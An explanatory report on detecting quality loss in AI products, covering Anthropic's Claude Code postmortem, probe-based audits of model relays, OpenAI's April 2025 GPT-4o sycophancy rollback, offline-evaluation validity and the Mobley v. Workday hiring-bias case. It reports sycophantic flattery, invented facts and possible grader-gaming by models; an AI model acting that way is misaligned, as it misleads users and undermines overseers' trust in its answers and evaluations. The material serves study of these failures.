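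The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's evaluations showed that at medium effort the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and told users in a dialog box. The evaluations had detected the loss of intelligence, but Anthropic wrongly judged it acceptable. When users complained, Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the new default until the company reversed the change.

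The deletion of old reasoning was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history so that Claude can see why it made each change. To save time and money, Anthropic also caches recently processed input, but the cache drops it after a period of inactivity. Anyone returning to a session after an hour would have to pay to reprocess the whole history, so engineers decided to remove old reasoning once, at that point. Because of the bug, after one idle hour, every later request in the session made the API discard all but the latest block of reasoning. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users called it forgetful and repetitive. The shortened history also no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

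This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of software tests, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When they later ran Anthropic's automated code reviewer on the faulty changes, with access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

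Anthropic wrote the length limits for Opus 4.7, a new and rather wordy model. The limits were 25 words between actions and 100 in a final reply, unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing showed no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This evaluation isolated the effect of a few words, which complaints could not have done.

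LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports a gap of roughly seven weeks between the first change and this explanation. Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company had initially implied that nothing was wrong. By the time the explanation came out, one group of users had done its own investigation.

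### The log analysis that Stella Laurenzo posted

In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude Code had become useless for complex engineering. Her complaint, issue no. 42796 in Claude Code's public repository, included a long analysis of session logs. Nolan (2026) summarised the analysis for Fortune in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. The GitHub user benvanik (2026) published a copy of the text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The copy credits benvanik with the data and the analysis software. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the report.

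The data covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls (the individual actions that the agent takes, such as reading or editing a file) between January 30 and April 1, 2026:

| Measure | Jan 30 to Feb 12 | Feb 13 to Mar 7 | Mar 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

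Claude was reading less before it changed code, and people were stopping it more often. A program can calculate both measures for every session because neither needs ground truth. But they describe how the agent worked, and reading less is not a defect in itself, since an agent needs to read less when its tasks are small or when it already has the relevant files in its context.

The team's work had also changed. In February, it ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a codebase, and in early March it expanded to five to ten or more sessions across ten projects. The percentages in the table imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the last, so the baseline from the good weeks is small and comes from different work. A script that caught Claude making excuses or stopping early fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. This figure, one of the report's most striking,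 is even weaker evidence because the team had written the script's list of phrases in response to incidents it had already seen, so the list was bound to fit the bad period better.

The analysis had linked the decline to a setting that Anthropic introduced in early March to hide the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied in the Hacker News thread *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* that the setting only changed what users could see. He added that transcripts saved under it contain no reasoning, so Claude might have misread them as evidence that the model had not reasoned.

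This was only a partial answer, because the analysis had estimated the length of hidden reasoning from the size of the signature attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks where both the signature and the text were available, signature size and text length had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, the median block had shrunk by about two thirds by late February, before the hiding began. Cherny named two changes that could have contributed. On February 9, Anthropic had introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason, and in early March it had lowered the default effort.

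Anthropic's postmortem later confirmed the central complaint, that Claude Code had got worse partly because of reduced reasoning. The bug that deleted old reasoning also fits the last days of the data, when interruptions rose to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic identified, although the postmortem does not verify every claim. The postmortem does not support the idea that hiding the reasoning caused the decline, or the suspicion that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy, which the company denies. The log data on rationing were noisy, and after March 8 estimated reasoning was actually shorter outside working hours.

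The timing remains a problem for both accounts. The number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the earliest change in Anthropic's postmortem. Adaptive thinking and the team's changing workload both fit that date better, but the logs cannot distinguish between them.

Cherny found some evidence against adaptive thinking. He had asked users to submit feedback on bad sessions so that his team could tell a fault from normal variation, and one user sent in several. After reading five transcripts, he reported as bcherny that effort was high on every request in the telemetry, which ruled out the lowered default. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that the model was allocating too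 little reasoning to some turns. Five sessions from one dissatisfied user are too few to establish how common this was, and the postmortem does not list it as a cause. The inquiry was still a good one, because it combined telemetry with review by a person who could recognise the false statements.

### What request logs and outside tests could have caught

Two of the causes were settings that Claude Code sent to the API with each request. The effort level was a parameter, and the instruction to discard old reasoning was a header, a line of control information sent with the request. A raw log of requests could therefore have exposed both, though this is an inference and no source reports that anyone used a log this way. A company that passed Claude Code's traffic through its own gateway would have seen "high" change to "medium" for everyone who had kept the default. It would also have seen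 the discard instruction repeated on every turn after a long pause. The length limits would have appeared in the log as new lines in the instructions.

Such logging was practical. *Reading the Claude Code Hidden Problem Analysis* (2026), a blog post, describes users who recorded about 17,000 Claude Code requests through a proxy, a program that sits between the client and the server. But an engineer who found "medium" in the log would still have had to run the same tasks at both levels to learn how the change affected quality. Such a log would have been of little use in 2025, when the faults were on Anthropic's servers and customers' requests stayed the same.

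Outside testers had trouble too. MarginLab runs 50 programming problems through Claude Code every day and publishes the pass rate. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in the rate is statistically significant if it reaches 13.8% in a day, 4.8% over 350 problems, or 2.3% over 1,400. The length limits were in force for four days, or about 200 problems, for which the threshold would be around 7%, so a 3% drop would probably have gone unnoticed. One commenter in the Hacker News thread about Laurenzo's analysis pointed out that the tracker showed no problem. That is some evidence that the lower effort did little damage on tasks of this type, but the test consists of separate problems and would be unlikely to include a session left idle for an hour.

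Nolan cites two other measurements that appear to disagree. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode, a company that tests code for security, found vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks with Opus 4.7, against 51% with the older Opus 4.1. If Veracode tested the models without Claude Code's instructions and settings, its nearly flat result would not reflect a fault in the harness and so could neither support nor refute the complaints. Kennedy's team tracked defects and completed tasks in its own work, which is closer to what users experienced, but that work may have changed, which is also a weakness of Laurenzo's logs.

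### Active probing

Organisations that buy access to a model through someone else also need to know whether they are getting the model they asked for. Many use relays, which offer many companies' models through a single API, and a dishonest relay can save money by substituting a cheaper model. The model name in the log doesn't prove which model replied, because the relay supplies that name. One way to check is active probing, which means sending fixed test prompts through an API and comparing the replies with those of a trusted source, or with earlier replies from the same API.

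*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 endpoints (addresses where an API offers a particular model) from "shadow APIs", which are unofficial resellers. The tests used prompts that bring out differences between models. Eleven endpoints failed the identity check, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 had response patterns resembling those of the Chinese models GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3.

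A cheaper test uses the odd habits of language models. When asked to choose a number at random, models favour certain numbers, and each model has its own preferences. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, turned this into a statistical test with four steps:

1. The auditor writes five simple questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as letters, numbers or colours.
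2. The auditor sends 250 requests to the relay and counts how often it gives each answer. The same questions go to an official API for the model, whose results the auditor can store and reuse.
3. For each question, a test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both APIs behave identically.
4. A formula combines the five p-values into one. It converts each p into tan((0.5 − p)π), averages the results, and converts the average back into a p-value.

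The formula gives great weight to a single very small p-value. If four questions show no clear difference (p-values of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6) and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined value is about 0.005, low enough to reject the relay's claim. This matters because two related models may differ on only a few questions.

Miao and colleagues tried the method on 16 models, substituting each for every other (240 pairs). They report high detection rates at an estimated cost of 0.3 to 4.8 US cents per audit, based on four of the models. The test rejects when the combined p-value is below 0.05, so an honest relay will fail about one audit in twenty. A company that audited an honest relay daily would get about 18 false alarms a year.

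A failed audit also does not identify the cause. Miao and colleagues found that minor configuration changes could make some models fail even when the relay was serving the right one. From outside, hidden instructions or an added search tool can look the same as a substitute model. Other methods may be better at separating these causes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that estimates the share of traffic a relay has diverted to another model. It estimated 0.53 when the researchers had replaced the model completely, and 0.04 when they had slightly changed the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. The first estimate was far below the correct value of 1, but it was also far above the second.

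Passing an audit is limited evidence that a relay serves the genuine model, because the relay can inspect incoming prompts, recognise the probes, and send only those to that model. Questions such as "pick a number" are easy to spot when they arrive 50 times in a row, so it is better to scatter them through ordinary traffic.

Probes can also detect when a model changes after purchase. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent hourly requests for a single token to 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. They recorded each token's log-probability, which measures how likely the model was to produce it. Small changes in the model or the software around it alter these figures. The researchers identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of these changes involved open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The researchers asked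 two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, about the changes. Neither would give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Not every change makes a model worse, so a buyer who detects one still has to test quality.

Many APIs do not provide log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that works without them. It looks for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to give different replies, so that even a tiny change to the model shifts its answers. The method was tested on 131 endpoints, and the paper reports that it costs a thirtieth as much as the alternatives.

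Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi K2 models, went further and tested whether other companies were running its model properly. Users had complained that Kimi K2 made mistakes in tool calls, and its quality seemed to vary with the company hosting it. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sent 4,000 test requests to each host and compared the responses with those of its own API. It measured how often a host's model called a tool in the same cases as the official one, and how many of the calls were in a valid format. The first measure is an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the host's tool calls that the official model also made, and R is the share of the official model's calls that the host's model made too. Because answers vary between runs, even the official API averaged only 84% against its own reference, and Moonshot accepted anything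 above 80%. The results for one version, Kimi K2 0905, on November 15, 2025 included these:

| Host | Tool calls made | Agreement with official API (F1) | Calls in valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | 1,274 | reference | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 80% or more | 100% |
| Together | 1,266 | 80% or more | 72% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 70% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 51% | 84% |

A customer could have found Together's problem by running a format check on ordinary traffic at its gateway. Groq would have passed that check perfectly, but its deployment called tools in noticeably different situations from the official deployment. A customer could learn this only by sending the same requests to both.

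Moonshot sells access to Kimi K2 itself and so benefits from its competitors' failures, but it published the code and half of the test set, which lets anyone repeat the comparison. A poor score did not imply fraud. Moonshot attributed failures to outdated software, a mismatch in how hosts labelled earlier tool calls, and the lack of a mechanism that forces the output into the right format. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer reports getting badly broken results on a first attempt to run Kimi K2 with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models.

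Moonshot released a broader set of checks with a later version, Kimi K2.6, and explains them in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported came from wrong settings, so the checks first confirm that a host enforces the right ones. They then test image reading, tool calls, programming and long mathematical answers, which can expose faults that short tests miss. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

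## User feedback as a measure of quality: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Claude's users complained because it had become worse at its work, but in April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update that users had liked in a trial. The update made GPT-4o, a model behind the ChatGPT assistant, more sycophantic, so it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

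### How thumbs-up ratings entered training

OpenAI updates the model in ChatGPT by training it further, partly through reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure things like whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

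The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. It added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had reason to use them, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it later concluded that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

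Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and user approval has the rest, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

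OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the post contains no experiment that separates the effects of the changes. OpenAI also wrote that the memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, but gave no evidence that it did so broadly. In a shorter post from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### What the checks before release found

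OpenAI tested the update in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Expert testing | Staff who design model behaviour talk to the model at length | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
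| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. The Model Spec discouraged it, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its release process. The A/B test could show that users liked the new answers, but not whether they liked them for being useful or for being flattering.

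OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". In a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison (2025) says the biggest mistake was overruling the experts on the basis of the automated evaluations and A/B tests.

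The expert testers were right this time, but their warning was vague. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI has not reported how often testers felt the same unease about updates that turned out well, so it is unclear how reliably such unease predicts a bad update. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI knew sycophancy was a risk and had no test for it. Even a vague warning from experienced testers was a good reason to write one before release.

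The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Over the following two days, OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

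User feedback therefore helped to cause the problem and later helped to expose it. OpenAI does not explain why the feedback after release was more informative than the A/B test. One likely reason is that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and a larger group produces more of the unusual conversations in which agreement does serious harm. Another is that people who are disturbed by a chatbot can describe what it did, which a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings doesn't show.

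### Why people approve of bad answers

The customer in the invented shop would probably have given the false answer about refunds a thumbs-up, because users often rate an answer before they can find out whether it is right. An average rating also gives little weight to rare harms. If an update pleases 99 users and encourages one to stop taking a necessary medicine, the average will probably rise.

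User ratings can miss harm to people other than the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was willing to disagree. Those who used the sycophantic model came away about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also trusted their model more. A preprint of the same research (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9% higher, but the other people in these conflicts had no opportunity to rate the chats.

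*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested accuracy more directly by comparing four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement while remaining respectful. Two sycophantic versions were told to be agreeable, one mildly and the other even at the expense of the facts. The baseline had no such instructions.

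The researchers first gave all four versions a general knowledge test with neutral questions. They then used a different set of questions, on which a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answer and argued for another one:

| Version | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after repeated pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
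| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The neutral test could not distinguish the versions. OpenAI's offline evaluations may have missed the problem in April 2025 for the same reason, since a mathematics benchmark doesn't include a user who insists on the wrong answer.

Naveed and Fain then recruited 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and gave each person one of the four versions to talk to. On a five-point scale, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust. The strongly sycophantic version averaged 4.47 for respect, and the baseline averaged 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust. The baseline and the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly on any of these ratings. A company that relied on these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the baseline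 to the strongly sycophantic version, despite the large difference in their accuracy under pressure.

In a second study, 198 people used the versions for feedback on emails they had written. An LLM judge rated the final emails similar in quality across all four groups, so the objective version's candour had no measurable benefit on this fairly easy task.

This experiment does not prove that people prefer false answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in conversations about policy, where there was often no correct answer. Their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so participants may have disliked how the objective version expressed disagreement. And if the user always argues against the first answer, a model that never changes its answer will score well, so a better test would include users who are right to object.

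Measured sycophancy also depends on the test. On another benchmark, in which a user only questioned the first answer, Naveed and Fain found that even the strongly sycophantic version made incorrect changes only 15.4% of the time, against 4.2% for the objective one. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a different sycophancy benchmark, cites evidence that phrasing a user's claim as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes the result. It also warns that researchers usually score sycophancy with an automated judge that has not been checked against human perception. A company should therefore compare its models on the same test with the same judge, and be wary of comparing percentages across benchmarks.

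### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to treating problems with deception, reliability, personality or other behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI had explained little about the April update because it expected the effects to be minor.

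OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when it uses feedback. This should help when people come to regret an answer, but it will help less when they never discover that the answer was wrong, or when they remain pleased with advice that harmed someone else.

OpenAI did test its next major model, GPT-5, for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports results on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons at length scored 0.040 (lower is better). OpenAI also scored a random sample of responses from early A/B tests. In that sample, the fast version was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

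This second test was the same kind of live experiment that had misled OpenAI in April, but it measured how sycophantic the answers were instead of whether users liked them. The results were preliminary, and the card gives only relative decreases, so readers cannot tell how often GPT-5 was still sycophantic. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If the same grader produced both the reward and the test results, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the grader.

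OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced a test for a related problem, emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. In the card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI reports that the new fast model did better on this test than the August version of its predecessor but slightly worse than the October version. A model could pass this test without correcting its users' mistakes, since it can encourage someone to see friends and still agree with everything they say.

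### When an offline score predicts a real outcome

OpenAI's offline evaluations and its A/B test agreed with each other, and both were wrong about sycophancy. Many companies face a more ordinary problem, which is that A/B tests are slow, and they would like to release some changes on the strength of offline scores alone. Mårten Schultzberg of Spotify examines when this is safe. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, distinguishes four claims that people make when they call an evaluation valid:

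| Level | Claim | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | The judge labels an answer as a person would | Agreement between judge and human labels |
| Whole system | The evaluation ranks different models as people would | Benchmark scores beside human preferences |
| Individual user | Within one experiment, a change affects the outcome only through the score | Score and outcome measured for the same users |
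| Change to the product | Across many changes, gains in the score predict gains in the outcome | Past changes with both measurements |

A release decision depends on the last of these claims, and Schultzberg proves that it can be false even when the claim about individual users is true. Standard validation usually tests only the first two. Even if the shop's judge agrees with its staff about which answers are clear, clearer answers may not reduce repeat calls.

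To check the last claim, a company has to compare the two measurements across its past changes, and both contain noise. Schultzberg gives the example of a support assistant with records of 200 past changes. The evaluation scores whether sampled replies resolve the customer's problem correctly. The real outcome is whether the problem stays resolved for seven days, without a human taking over or the customer coming back. He measures how closely gains in the score track gains in the outcome with R², the squared correlation, which is 0 if the score's gains don't help predict the outcome's gains and 1 if they predict them perfectly. The true R² in his example is 0.6.

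Noise in either measurement makes the relationship look weaker. The size of this effect depends on reliability, which is the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences between the changes:

1. For the evaluation, the true effects have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, so the reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.
2. For the A/B tests, the true effects and the noise both have a variance of 0.09, so the reliability is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5.
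3. The observed R² is the product of the two reliabilities and the true value: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A team that found 0.24 in its records might abandon a useful evaluation. Schultzberg corrects for this by estimating the noise from each test's reported error and subtracting it from the observed variances, which on average recovers the variances of the true effects. Without this step, including more past changes would not help, because the uncorrected estimate converges to 0.24.

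Even with a true R² of 0.6, the evaluation can replace only a minority of A/B tests. If the company accepts a risk of at most 10% that a change it releases is useless or harmful, it can release changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 percentage points and reject those that lower it by at least 3.02. In the example, the company can release about 14% of changes and reject 6% on this basis, but it still needs an A/B test for the remaining 80%.

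An LLM judge can introduce an error that this correction does not remove. In Schultzberg's example, the judge marks 90% of good answers from the old version as good but only 87% of those from the new one, perhaps because it scores the new style lower. This turns a true improvement of 2 percentage points into an apparent loss of 0.25 points. Adding test questions makes the result more precise but does not remove the bias. People have to label answers from both versions to find it.

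Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 past headline tests from Upworthy, an American media site. Each test measured the share of readers who clicked, though none involved a change to an AI product. He asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The ratings and click rates were both fairly precise, yet after correction R² was only 0.023. His rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to release a headline without a test, so all 183 would have needed A/B testing.

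The weak result is unsurprising, since withholding information may be what attracts clicks to a headline. The example is useful because noise cannot explain the result, but a judge that rated how enticing the headlines were might have done better. The result also doesn't show that the judge was wrong about clarity.

The same distinction limits how much the method could have helped with GPT-4o. Schultzberg takes the online outcome as given, so if that outcome is user approval, a perfect evaluation predicts approval. OpenAI's A/B test had already measured approval, and the result was favourable. OpenAI had also released only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, far too few for a reliable estimate. Schultzberg's simulations use between 100 and 400 past changes, and he warns against mixing different kinds of change to enlarge the sample. In one of his constructed examples,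 two groups of changes each have an R² of zero, but pooling them gives 0.81.

### Random audits after release

Once a company starts releasing changes on evaluation scores alone, it stops measuring their real effects. High scores might later stop bringing real improvements, perhaps because developers have learned to write prompts that the judge rates highly. The company's records may show almost no sign of this, because the remaining A/B tests cover changes with middling scores, where the relationship between scores and real effects may look much as it did before.

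Schultzberg's remedy is to run A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that would otherwise go out untested. He calls these audit experiments. The sample has to be random because staff might otherwise audit only the changes they already doubt, and the results would not represent the rest.

He simulated a company in which large gains in the score suddenly stopped producing real gains. Without audits, the company kept releasing about 19 of every 150 proposed changes per period. Of these, 31% were useless or harmful, though the rule was meant to limit this share to 10%. Monitoring only the remaining A/B tests detected the break in 1.7% of the simulated runs. Auditing 40% of releases detected it in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after it began.

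These figures come from one simulated scenario, and Schultzberg leaves the best audit rate open. The audits need not delay a release, because the company can give the new version to most users and keep a small group on the old one for comparison. A company that releases few changes on the basis of evaluations alone has to audit a larger share of them to collect enough results, but its evaluations are then replacing few A/B tests.

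## Bias: automated screening of job applicants

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's hiring software, and that all of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software for personnel, payroll and purchasing. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), *Mobley v. Workday* is the first broad challenge to the algorithms in AI hiring software. None of the rejections would have looked unusual on its own in a log, because most job applications fail.

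In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him proceed on disparate impact, a theory under which a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she drew an inference from the number and timing of the rejections, some of which arrived outside business hours or within an hour of the application. She also ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, though it could still be liable as the agent of employers who had handed part of their hiring to its tools.

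In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action on the age claim, so other applicants aged 40 and over could be notified of the case and choose to join. More than 15,000 have joined. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) sets three conditions for membership. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire, and that result must have reached the employer or caused an automatic rejection.

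The plaintiffs have since won most of the disputes about what they may claim. In March 2026, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants (HR Dive). In June she allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools there, but she dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had added it without permission (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). In September the plaintiffs asked for class status (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Workday says the proposed classes would include millions of applicants. On November 10 it opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate,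 and Workday denies that they do.

### What the plaintiffs have to prove

To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity between groups, identify the practice at issue, and show that the practice caused the disparity. Lin held that the disparity is a question about the whole collective, so it does not depend on any one member's qualifications or rejection rate. A log of single decisions can contain each applicant's score and outcome and still lack most of the evidence:

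| Evidence | What it would help to show | Position in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Features each employer switched on | Whether AI could have assessed an application | Workday can see this |
| Scores of individual applications | Whether AI did assess it, and how | Workday can look up one tool's scores if customers consent |
| Applicants' age, race, sex and disability | Whether outcomes differ between groups | Workday says the data from discovery contain no ages |
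| Employers' own rules and decisions | Whether the tool or the employer caused a gap | Workday says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation |
| Workday's bias tests | Whether Workday found a gap | A judge held that attorney-client privilege protects them |

The first two rows are ordinary operational records, and they are the best evidence available here. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that, for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Only the logs can settle whether it did.

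In the same filing, Workday says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence for either side, because most applicants everywhere are rejected or hear nothing, and people who join a lawsuit over rejections are not a random sample. It would be more useful to compare the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants at the 112 employers with the gap at the others.

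The plaintiffs argue in their motion that quick rejections in the evening, overnight or at weekends suggest that no human reviewed the application. That is a fair inference, but an employer's own rule, such as automatically rejecting anyone without a required licence, works just as fast. Lin has said that Workday would not be liable for merely carrying out criteria that an employer chose, so a timestamp cannot prove the causal link.

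### Selection rates

A constructed example shows why the group field matters. Suppose a company's screening tool receives 2,000 applications a month and passes 400 of them. The log shows a steady pass rate of 20%. Someone then matches the log with a field that it lacks, the applicant's group:

| | Applied | Passed | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
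| All applicants | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |

Group B's selection rate divided by group A's is 0.10/0.30, or 0.33. Under the four-fifths guideline, which US agencies adopted in 1978 for race, sex and ethnic group, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.8 without changing the total number passed, the tool would have to pass at least 178 people from group B and no more than 222 from group A. The overall pass rate in the log would still be 20% with any such split, including 200 from each group.

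The ratio measures the size of the gap but doesn't show whether chance could explain it. If both groups had a 20% probability of passing, the difference between their rates would have a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)), or about 1.8 percentage points. The observed difference of 20 points is about 11 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance.

The plaintiffs in *Mobley* use the second kind of figure. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, reports their claim that rejection rates differ from expected outcomes by more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. Differences of that many standard deviations are very unlikely to arise by chance, but that number depends on how many people applied as well as the size of the gap. With a million applicants in each group, selection rates of 20.5% and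 19.5% would be almost 18 standard deviations apart, with a ratio of 0.95. A court therefore also needs the selection rates for comparable jobs, because pooling jobs that are easy and hard to get can create a gap or hide one.

### Paired tests

Selection rates compare different people. A paired test compares the same CV with itself. An evaluator takes 500 CVs, runs each through the tool twice, and changes only the name, so that the first version suggests group A and the second group B. Suppose the results are these:

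- 40 CVs pass only under the group A name.
- 15 CVs pass only under the group B name.
- The other 445 get the same result both times.

If the name made no difference, the 55 CVs whose result changed should split roughly evenly between the two directions. The McNemar test measures the departure from an even split by dividing the squared difference by the sum: (40 − 15)²/(40 + 15) = 625/55, or 11.4. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 one time in twenty, and a value of 11.4 or more less than one time in a thousand. The net difference is 25 CVs out of 500, so the group B name lowers the pass rate by five percentage points.

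Random variation in a language model's answers would also make some CVs pass once and fail once. This should happen about equally often in each direction, so it adds to both counts and makes a real difference harder to detect. The evaluator should also use many names for each group, because the two names in a single pair might suggest different ages or social classes.

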